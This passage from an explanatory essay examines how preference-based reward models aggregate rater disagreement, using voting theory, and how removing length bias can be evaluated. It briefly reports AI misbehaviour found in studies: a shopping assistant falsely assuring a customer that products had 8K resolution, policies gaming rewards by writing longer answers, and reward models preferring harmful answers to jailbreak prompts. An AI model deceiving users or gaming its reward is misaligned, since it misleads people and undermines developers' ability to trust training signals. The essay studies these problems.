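If neither kind of mistake is present, A's extra length biases the label only relative to a way of asking that the developer has chosen and is prepared to defend. If the rater favours A under every reasonable way of asking, she simply prefers length. Here her choice changes with the question, so neither 0.6 nor −0.2 is the true margin.

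## When raters disagree, whose reward is the true one?

Even if no change of wording could shift any rater's preferences, a developer would still have to turn the raters' different rankings into one score per answer. On the aggregation view, the group has no reward until somebody picks a rule for combining them. Mathematicians have worked out which rule a Bradley–Terry fit applies.

### Five raters and three answers

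Suppose answer C is now correct but only 30 words long, while A has 400 words and B has 150. Three of the five raters like detail and rank the answers A, B, C. The other two want a short answer, but not as short as C, and rank them B, C, A.

A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A wins both of its head-to-head contests. The Borda score, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, instead averages an answer's share of the votes over all its rivals:

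- A: (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2

B comes first because all five raters prefer it to C. If we fit a Bradley–Terry model to these votes, it also puts B first, and gets the contest between A and B the wrong way round:

| Contest | Share of raters | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted rewards put B ahead of A by 0.31. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of writing B instead of A by about 21. Refitting after deleting C from the data puts A ahead of B by 0.41, and training then multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by about 58.

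Someone checking these two reward models for length bias would find that the first scores the 150-word answer above the 400-word one and the second does the reverse, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda scores whenever labels depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as which rater gave the label.

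The proof is short. Training adjusts each answer's score until the wins that the model predicts for the answer add up to the wins it really had. In the table, A's predicted shares of 42% and 78% add up to 120%, as do its real shares of 60% and 60%. If we count every answer as tied with itself, the condition for each answer y is

Borda score of y = average over all answers z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

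The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly. If raters see some pairs more often than others, the average gives those pairs more weight. A real model also computes all its scores with the same parameters, which causes separate problems (discussed below).

As a voting rule, the Borda score favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. Two raters put A last, and none put B last. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that the rule rewards blandness.

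It also depends on which answers are in the data. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of B, and raters have no preference among the four versions. A still gets 60% of the votes against every rival, so its Borda score stays at 0.6. Each version of B now scores (0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1.0)/5 = 0.58, and A comes first again. Language models produce paraphrases all the time, so this is a practical problem.

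Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, so that near-copies don't each count in full. A developer who uses it has to define "near". The survey lists verbosity among the surface differences that near-copies can have. If her measure of distance treats A as a wordier copy of B, the method will give them nearly equal rewards, and she will have assumed that length doesn't matter without mentioning bias.

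### Votes as evidence

Is B's first place a mistake? The answer depends on what the votes are for, and there are two old readings.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet treated votes as fallible judgements about which option is really best. On this view, a voting rule is an estimator, like the astronomers' average of many readings. Condorcet assumed that there is one correct ranking and that each vote between two options independently has the same chance of agreeing with it. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that under these assumptions the most likely ranking is the one that conflicts with the fewest votes. Choosing that ranking is known as the Kemeny rule.

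Our five raters cast 15 votes, three each. The ranking A, B, C conflicts with four of them, and B, A, C conflicts with five, so A, B, C is the most likely ranking. But the top of the most likely ranking isn't always the answer most likely to be best. To find that answer, we have to add up the probabilities of all the rankings with the same winner. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand:

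| Chance that a vote is right | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 70% | 62% | 37% | 1% |

When raters do only slightly better than a coin toss, B is more likely than A to be the best option. Young points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives the better estimate, so Condorcet wasn't strictly right that an option which beats every other is always the most likely to be best. A realist therefore needs to know how reliable the raters are before she can dismiss the reward model's choice of B on the grounds that A wins its contests.

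On this reading, it also makes sense for C to affect the comparison of A and B, because five votes out of five for B over C are evidence that B is good.

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority in a large group can be almost infallible. Suppose that one of two options is correct and that each voter, independently of the others, picks it 60% of the time. A majority vote among five people is then right about 68% of the time, and among 101 people about 98%. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. The theorem can't show that one option is truly better, because it assumes that one is.

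The raters must also do better than chance. Suppose B is better and each rater would pick it 60% of the time, but a shared taste for length lowers this to 40%. A majority vote of five raters is then right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 only 2%, so adding raters makes the wrong result more likely.

Independence fails just as easily. Dietrich and List observe in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually base their votes on one shared body of evidence, so misleading evidence misleads all of them. Raters also see the same two texts, instructions and screen layout. If A's headings make it look more thorough than it is, they can mislead every rater.

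A defender could require independence only among raters who face the same pair under the same conditions. Their remaining errors may well be independent, since one rater might misread a sentence while another gets distracted. But then the raters have to be better than chance on that particular pair, even when its headings are misleading, which is much harder to believe. In a working paper also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) conclude that the two premises are in fundamental tension.

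So on Condorcet's reading, debiasing is meant to correct an error that voting can't cancel, though we still can't detect that error from the votes alone.

### Votes as claims

On the other reading, the raters are expressing their own preferences, not estimating anything. If three people want detail and two want brevity, all five are right about what they want, and the rule has to settle a conflict between them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment is largely a problem of this kind, because people with different values can legitimately disagree. Developers should then judge a rule as we judge an electoral system, by whether it treats people reasonably.

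You can't tell from the rule alone which reading its users have in mind. In a second article, *Condorcet's theory of voting*, Young (1990) found that Condorcet's estimator can also be justified without assuming a correct ranking exists, because it is the only rule with certain attractive properties. A developer could adopt it because she thinks raters are imperfect measures of a correct ranking or because she thinks the rule is fair.

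Most label sets probably contain both mistakes and real differences in preference. Raters may disagree about a response because one wrongly thinks an example in it is inaccurate, or because one has less time to read. Only the first is an error to average out, but labels don't include the raters' reasons.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

If there is nothing to estimate, we might hope that fairness alone would pick out one rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that it can't, at least given some conditions that sound very mild. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and asked for three things:

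- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B, and never on C.
- **No dictator:** there isn't one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

No rule that always produces a ranking satisfies all of them. The Borda score fails independence, as the example with five raters shows. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, as if the raters were indifferent.

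Arrow's theorem therefore counts against the idea that a group has a reward which any reasonable rule would find, but not against the idea that there is a correct ranking in Condorcet's sense. A rule that estimates this ranking has no reason to satisfy Arrow's independence condition, because votes about C can be informative about how A and B compare.

The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings, and rankings leave out how much people care. A rule that maximised people's average gain would avoid the theorem, but comparisons don't contain the information it needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a simple proof with two options. Suppose that switching from the first option to the second makes half the population better off by 3 and the other half worse off by 1, so the average gain is 1. If instead half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is −1. Both populations split 50–50 in every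 comparison, so no method can distinguish them using choices alone.

The Borda order matches the order of average benefit if people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. Differences in length probably break the first condition, because people are likely to disagree more about a 400-word answer than about a 150-word one.

### Axioms for a reward model

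Ge and colleagues ask which such conditions, or axioms, a reward model can satisfy when it has to generalise to new answers. They assume that it computes each reward as a weighted sum of the answer's features. This is roughly what happens in the last layer of a real reward model if the developer keeps the other layers fixed. They concentrate on two axioms:

1. **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one answer to another, it must have the higher reward. This is Arrow's unanimity condition. With our five raters, it rules out any reward that puts C above B.
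2. **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority verdicts on all pairs fit together into one ranking, and the model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so. Here it requires A, B, C, and so it rules out the Borda order.

The usual training method fails both axioms. Its failure on the first is more surprising, because an unrestricted Borda ranking always satisfies that axiom. The shared weights cause the failure. Ge and colleagues construct six answers, three of which are near-copies of the other three, and a population in which everyone prefers one answer to its near-copy. The weights that best fit all the votes together put those two in the opposite order, because the large differences between other answers dominate the fit. This happens even though, for each rater, some set of weights reproduces that rater's ranking perfectly. The same failure occurs for a family of training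 objectives that includes Bradley–Terry.

They also prove that no linear rule of this kind can satisfy Pareto optimality if it uses only the winner of each majority vote. Their own rule satisfies both axioms. It starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and fills the ranking from the top down. Each place goes to the answer with the most wins among those that some set of weights could put there while respecting every unanimous preference. The researchers stress that their results are theoretical, and they don't claim that the rule trains better chatbots.

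*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) makes this more practical with an algorithm that handles incomplete rankings and majority cycles. The algorithm violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model, but making it efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem.

### Which rules do researchers now propose?

Some developers have already stopped using the Borda score, perhaps unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the raters' split votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training, treating the minority votes as noise. This in effect produces the Copeland rule. For our five raters, it puts A first, whereas training on the raw votes puts B first, so a routine data-cleaning step determines which answer users see.

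An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, choose the voting rule deliberately by changing the training objective. In their Copeland version, the benefit of agreeing with a vote levels off as the margin grows, so the model gains little by widening an already clear win. A second version approximates the Kemeny rule. Their guarantee about the best margin for the Copeland version covers one pair at a time, and for a single pair, ordinary Bradley–Terry training also favors the majority's choice. The differences appear only when many pairs compete, and the supporting experiments for that case use synthetic data.

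Another approach replaces the single score with a maximal lottery, which assigns each answer a probability so that no other assignment would beat it in an average head-to-head vote. With our five raters, it always picks A. With the three raters whose preferences form a circle, it picks each answer a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards this target directly.

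Halpern and colleagues cite a result in favour of the maximal lottery. It assumes that raters choose by a Bradley–Terry formula with their own private rewards, and it concerns how far a rule can fall short of the highest possible average benefit in the worst case. The more decisively people choose, the worse every rule can do, because a decisive vote reveals little about whether the stakes were large or small. The maximal lottery's worst case is about as good as any rule can achieve when each rater compares one pair. Picking the Borda winner can be at least twice as bad when choices are very decisive.

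| Rule | Winner among A, B and C | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (ordinary training) | B | can reject an answer that wins every contest |
| Copeland | A | ignores how large each majority is |
| Kemeny | A | requires a search over whole rankings |
| Maximal lottery | A | answers at random when majorities form a cycle |

All four can change their verdict on two answers when a third enters the comparison.

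### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model could also record that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use distributional rewards, which give each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. The range can be described by, for instance, an average and a spread. The spread would be wide for A and narrow for B. The developer can then train the policy on a low point in the range, which penalises answers that some people strongly dislike.

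They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels record which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They relabelled half the data with GPT-3.5, so that the model couldn't guess the criterion from the prompt. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One of the distributional models preferred the harmful answer for 32% of these prompts when they used its average reward, but for only 13% when they used a very low point in its range. Its accuracy at predicting helpfulness was then 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

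Caution about disagreement is another voting rule, one that favours the raters who object most. Favouring them seems a good tradeoff when they object that an answer helps someone commit a crime. For A and B, though, the same method would let the two raters who dislike long answers overrule the three who like them.

Personalised rewards avoid the vote by scoring answers separately for each user. Three of our raters would get A and two would get B. Developers don't have enough labels to train a full reward model for each person, so they learn a few shared components and fit only each person's weights on them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough. Halpern and colleagues warn that such systems may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Some answers, such as the default for a new user, must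 also serve everyone.

Freedman uses personalised rewards as voters. A language model proposes several answers, a jury of 30 simulated people ranks them, and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. In a small demonstration, she drew juries from invented populations meant to resemble the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and asked them about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, they did so for only one of three questions. She wrote the populations' values by hand, so the results are not evidence about real people. But the choice of rule probably matters most when voters differ most, as it did in this demonstration.

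### Can a vote be wrong?

A realist will object that a vote can go against people who should have won it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favor answers that leave it out. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the grant may never hear of it.

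Someone who holds the aggregation view can agree that this result is bad and blame the choice of raters, without assuming a hidden reward. If the raters don't represent the chatbot's users, the developer should recruit others or reweight their votes. But suppose 80% of the users are rich, and the raters match them exactly. Leaving out the grant still seems wrong. Say that hearing about it makes a rich student worse off by 1 and a poor student better off by 10. The average gain from mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, even though four in five raters vote against doing so.

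The defender can now blame the rule for ignoring how much is at stake. I think this is right, but it concedes something to the realist, because the complaint relies on a fact about how much the students benefit, which the vote either measured wrongly or didn't measure at all. This doesn't mean the largest total gain should always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

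Ignorance is a simpler case. If every rater approves a faulty program because none of them notices the fault, no voting rule can correct the mistake. Raters can also vote dishonestly. If two of the three raters who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda score drops from 0.7 to 0.5 and A wins. Even someone who thinks the voting rule creates the group's reward can say that the rule was applied to false labels.

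The aggregation view has its own definition of bias, which Kitch and Shah (2026) apply to the reviewers of an AI conference in *Learning What Evaluators Value*. Reviewers scored each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation, then gave an overall rating. Kitch and Shah estimated how the community as a whole turns the three scores into a rating, and counted each reviewer's departure from this as bias. Under a simplified model of the process, they estimate that removing this bias would change nearly 16% of decisions. By this standard, a rater who gives length far more weight than her colleagues do is biased, but a taste that all the raters share doesn't count as bias, as with Edgeworth's critics.

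### Reweighting the votes for A

Suppose the original margin of 0.6, with 65% of raters choosing A, comes from raters with firm and opposite tastes. Subtracting a length bias of 0.8 multiplies the odds of a vote for A by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45, which lowers A's predicted share from 65% to 45%. The developer would get the same prediction by counting each vote for A as 0.45 of a vote and each vote for B as a whole vote.

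The correction discounts some raters' votes, so it needs the kind of reason we would demand for discounting votes anywhere else. Perhaps the raters skimmed while the chatbot's users read every word, so the votes for A come disproportionately from people unlike the users. Or perhaps the people who voted for A missed that its examples repeat each other. The developer could check either claim by surveying users or asking raters what they noticed, but a trend between score and length doesn't support either one.

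If instead every rater leans slightly towards A, choosing it 65% of the time, there is no minority to protect or unrepresentative group to discount. The correction puts B first even though every rater prefers A, so it violates even the unanimity condition. A developer who still wants to make the correction has to argue that all the raters are mistaken, or that they are the wrong people to ask.

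## What could show that a debiased reward is more correct?

A developer who subtracts 0.8 from A's margin overrules most of her raters, so she needs evidence that B is the better answer. Papers on debiasing usually offer a higher test score as evidence. That evidence is weaker when the test's right answers come from the same assumptions as the correction, as they often do.

### Where a test gets its right answers

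The easiest test is to hold back some of the raters' labels and count how many the reward model predicts. But if the raters themselves overrate length, this test penalises a reward model for correcting that bias. Suppose response B is truly better, but 65% of raters pick the longer response, A. A reward model that ranks A higher agrees with 65% of the labels for this pair, while a perfectly corrected one agrees with only 35%. A small loss of accuracy after debiasing, which Bu and colleagues counted against uniform corrections, could therefore mean either that the debiasing worked or that it failed.

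Benchmarks such as RewardBench use pairs of answers in which someone has already chosen the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no neutral way to choose. Experts can compare two documents side by side or mark each one against a checklist (a rubric), but each method "is itself a definition of quality", so we can't use either one to grade the other.

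They avoided this problem by creating the differences in quality themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged them. Rankings from the lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, while rankings from their rubric scores barely matched it (0.15). This favours comparisons if the prompts produced the intended quality. But if the prompts for better documents also produced longer ones, lawyers who preferred longer documents would also have matched the intended order closely.

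Many researchers use another AI model as the judge, and its preferences then become the standard. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. An AI judge rated the teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and the language model's feedback higher.

Researchers can also easily suspect an AI judge of the wrong bias. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, checks whether AI judges unduly favour rewriting a sentence over editing it lightly. The judges chose the rewrite 66.7% of the time, but people chose it 83.3% of the time, so correcting the judges to favour rewrites less would have moved them further from people's choices. The percentages seem to represent only 8 and 10 pairs out of 12, so this is weak evidence about judges in general.

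### Correcting the test as well as the reward

Length-controlled win rates have a more serious problem, because they contain the correction they are supposed to test. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses AlpacaEval's regression. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) makes a similar correction to a judge's scores and describes the result as "free from length bias".

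Suppose again that half of the 0.8 trend reflects quality, so A truly leads B by 0.2. The debiased reward subtracts all 0.8 and wrongly puts B ahead by 0.2. A length-controlled judge that starts from the same margin and subtracts the same 0.8 agrees with the debiased reward because it makes the same error.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) treats a model's drop under length control as a measure of how much of its score came from length rather than quality. This is valid only if the extra length added nothing useful. The same caution applies to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which compares ways of limiting length during training. After length control, its own method scores 17.3 on a set of hard prompts, while a policy trained on quality alone, which writes much longer answers, scores 16.6. If the correction removed credit for useful content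 rather than just bias, these scores don't show that the shorter answers are as good.

Researchers can avoid the regression by comparing only answers of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) does this for medical language models, using answers whose lengths are within about 20% of each other. One model won 56.9% of these comparisons according to one AI judge and 48.1% according to another, so the judges disagreed about which model was better even when the answers were similar in length. For four other model comparisons, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had answers of similar length. The method also can't help with A and B, because it would exclude them.

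### A reward model that plays the truth

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had no known true reward to compare against, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) they stipulated one. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

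Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models, each with a different amount of noise in its labels. The researchers optimised a policy against each model and measured the result using the others as the gold standard. Accuracy on RewardBench predicted the outcome fairly well when the reward model was only used to pick the best of several answers (a rank correlation of 0.75), but less well under reinforcement learning (0.61). Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different losses.

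Simulations like these are a good way to study how optimisation goes wrong, but they can't show that a real debiased reward is more correct. If the gold model gives longer answers higher scores, removing that length effect from the smaller model counts as an error. If the researcher instead creates the smaller model's score by adding a length bonus to the gold score, subtracting the bonus is guaranteed to recover the gold score.

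The choice of gold model matters, too. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score replies to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary. The rankings all correlated positively, but they varied a lot. The highest-scoring reply was "LOVE" for one model and "freedom" for another from the same developer.

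### When the bias moves somewhere else

Lamparth and colleagues prove that even knowing the true reward of every answer in the developer's test set would not be enough.

They start with a list of features, such as length, stated confidence and flattery. A listed feature is spurious if it tells us nothing more about the average true reward once we know the prompt and the other listed features. For length, this means

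E[R | prompt, other features, length] = E[R | prompt, other features],

where R is the true reward and E is an average over the answers in the test set. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on what else is on the list. If the list includes the number of useful examples, length may add nothing. If it doesn't, length will help to predict the true reward, because long answers like A tend to contain more examples, and it will count as relevant.

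They then compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the debiased reward. There are four main outcomes:

| | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward rises** | success | success with a shifted bias |
| **True reward falls** | over-correction | substitution |

Substitution means training has replaced one bias with another. If the true reward stays the same, the outcome still counts as substitution when another spurious feature changes, and as no effect when no other spurious feature changes.

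Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can tell the four main outcomes apart. Their proof uses a simplified setting in which the features follow normal distributions and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let a be the weight on length that debiasing removes. Compared with training on the original reward, the average amount of feature j in the policy's answers then changes by

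−(a/β) × covariance of length and feature j,

where the covariance describes the starting model's own answers. It is positive if the starting model's longer answers have more of the feature and negative if they have less. Take a = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and scale every feature to have a variance of 1. Four starting models can then give four different results:

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
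|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | success |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | success with a shifted bias |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 | substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | over-correction |

In the substitution case, the starting model's longer answers hedge more and are also better, so the original reward for length encouraged both hedging and quality. Once that reward is removed, the policy hedges less and its answers get worse.

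All four cases have the same test set, original scores, debiased scores and true rewards, so any benchmark result that depends only on these must also be the same. The cases differ only in how length, confidence and quality are correlated in the starting model's writing, and a benchmark made of other models' answers doesn't contain that information.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but with β at 0.1, training then favours A by a factor of about 20 instead of 400.

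Results from real reward models support the same conclusion. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary for good training but not sufficient. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models did about equally well on three benchmarks, but the policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed in general performance even though its reward rose throughout. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that policies trained with a small reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a large one.

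Measuring the trained policies does separate the four outcomes. This half of the result is almost true by definition, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by what the policies write, but it is still useful in practice. Developers can briefly train policies on the reward before and after debiasing, starting from at least two different models, and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

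### What happened when researchers measured the policy

To show substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a well-regarded reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each run with four random seeds and tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on factual questions that the model answers in its own words (TriviaQA).

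| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty caused none of them, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

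The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for how it did so. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower, and so pushes the policy towards flat statements. They didn't test directly whether the policy had come to depend more on the reward for confidence, and confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15. The accuracy figure for the larger penalty is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. At the smaller penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from noise, so a milder correction may be safe.

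They also re-tested the calibration that Huang and colleagues had used to remove length bias. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the best one, with and without the calibration. Across all the AlpacaEval answers together, the calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But pooling the prompts hid what happened among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between. There the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and one model went from mildly favouring long answers (+0.09) to clearly favouring short ones (−0.23).

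Calibration had mixed effects on the chosen answers. In length-controlled comparisons, the answers chosen with calibration did slightly worse than those chosen without it for two reward models, slightly better for two and about the same for one. On school mathematics problems, calibration lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model and by about a point on average.

These results show that the calibration is unreliable, but not that it usually does harm. All the AlpacaEval win rates were within two points of 50%, and they have the usual problem of length control. Lamparth and colleagues also used only the default correction strength, which is adjustable. The linear probe of Fein and colleagues did better in the same test, improving the win rate for four of the five models, but Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers.

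Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, sometimes only in the re-test. Another 12 measured trained policies and found an improvement, but didn't report whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 didn't measure the true reward of a policy's answers. So none of the 30 established that the true reward had improved without other biases growing, though some may well have achieved this.

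### Who decides what is spurious?

The four outcomes depend on which features are listed as spurious, and preference data alone can't settle that. Lamparth and colleagues reply that anyone who targets a feature for debiasing is declaring it spurious, so the framework applies whether or not the declaration is correct.

Letting developers declare which features are spurious makes the framework widely applicable, but the declaration then replaces the definition. The paper says its definition would generally class length as relevant, because length can make an answer more complete. So a developer who penalises length is declaring it spurious when the definition would probably class it as relevant.

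The rest of the list matters just as much. Suppose that debiasing makes a policy write more answers like B and hedge less, and that the true reward goes up. If the developer has listed confidence as spurious, she will count this as a success with a shifted bias. If she left confidence off the list because she thinks readers benefit from plain statements, she will count the same policy, with the same measurements, as simply a success.

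She must also supply the true reward. In the experiment with the length penalty, this was accuracy on TriviaQA, which suits factual questions but not a letter of condolence. She can therefore use the framework to check a debiased reward against a standard that someone has already chosen, and to see whether other listed biases have changed. Lamparth and colleagues claim only "no substitution within the measured panel" of features.

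### Checking facts and consistency

Some tests need fewer decisions of this kind. Everyone can accept the answer key for TriviaQA, whatever they think a preference is, so the fall from 0.56 to 0.41 is hard to dismiss. Accuracy can also be evidence in favour of a reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training with the large reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics contest than training with the small one. But accuracy is little help in choosing between A and B, because both answers are correct, and a correction that turned every A into a B would leave accuracy unchanged. We can use an answer key to show that debiasing has damaged a policy, but not to show that the shorter of two correct answers is better.

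A developer can also look for contradictions. If a judge prefers A when A comes first and B when B comes first, at least one verdict is wrong, and she can tell this without knowing which answer is better. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test with ten kinds of disturbance, including typos, irrelevant details and format changes. It measures how much each one lowers the predicted probability that a rater will choose the preferred answer. If typos reduced A's margin over B from 0.6 to 0.2, that probability would fall from 65% to 55%, but an accuracy score would miss the change because A would still rank first.

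They call a reward model unsuitable for a kind of disturbance only if the drop is statistically significant and exceeds a tolerance that the user sets. In their experiments, the weaknesses they found also affected systems trained with these reward models.

Editing answers can expose preferences in a reward model that are hard to defend. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the reward model they used in their own training runs. The audit, by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, changed answers in various ways while keeping their length the same. The reward model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with invented supporting details, while a strong AI judge preferred the originals. It is hard to think of an account of the true reward in which triple spaces improve an explanation.

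Even so, stability is only a minimum requirement, because a reward model that counted words would be perfectly stable under reordering. As with the rewritten answers, a stability test is evidence against length bias only if the developer already assumes that length shouldn't matter.

### Asking raters again

She could also tell raters about the length difference and ask them to judge again. No one seems to have published exactly this experiment, but *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) uses a design that would work for it. In one of its tasks, annotators see another person's rating of a film review and the reasons for it, decide whether they agree, and then give their own rating. The instructions say that they needn't agree. People and language models get the same instructions, and the paper concludes that revision works for people but not for language models. If so, a developer shouldn't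 use an AI judge in place of raters who are reconsidering their judgments.

Suppose 65 of 100 raters pick A. After someone points out that A is more than twice as long, 25 switch to B and 5 switch to A, which leaves 45 for A. The simple regression predicted the same share after subtracting 0.8, but this match may support the correction less strongly than it appears to. The remark may have worked as a hint to check for padding, or the raters may just have read more carefully the second time.

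The developer would need a second group of raters who only reread the answers, and a third who are told that B has fewer examples. If 55 of the second group pick A, rereading caused half of the shift. If the remark about examples moves raters towards A just as strongly, they are following whatever she draws attention to, and their second verdicts are no better a standard than their first.

### Asking users after they know the outcome

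Users can also judge an answer after seeing its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with 200 people and a shopping assistant. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the assistant about the products' features. Participants rated the assistant right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

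Half the participants used an assistant trained on immediate ratings. The other half used one trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. A language model had supplied both sets of training ratings, but the ratings below come from the participants:

| Assistant trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
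| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The first ratings did not reveal that one assistant was much worse than the other, perhaps because training on immediate ratings rewards false reassurance. In one example, an assistant trained this way told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

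This is some of the best evidence that raters' first judgements can be wrong by their own standards. The result is easy to interpret partly because the researchers assigned the requirements, so raters could change their ratings after learning more without changing their taste in televisions. The researchers didn't test a correction for length or any other named feature, but developers could evaluate one in the same way.

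Outcomes can also mislead. Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief may lose because the facts are against the client, so an evaluator who predicts court results isn't necessarily judging the quality of the writing. If enough users are randomly assigned, this kind of luck should affect both groups equally.

To test the correction that puts B first, the developer could train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then randomly assign users to them. A week later, she could test what the users remember and ask whether the reading was worth their time. She wouldn't need to decide in advance how many minutes a correct answer is worth, because the users would know what they had learned and how long it took.

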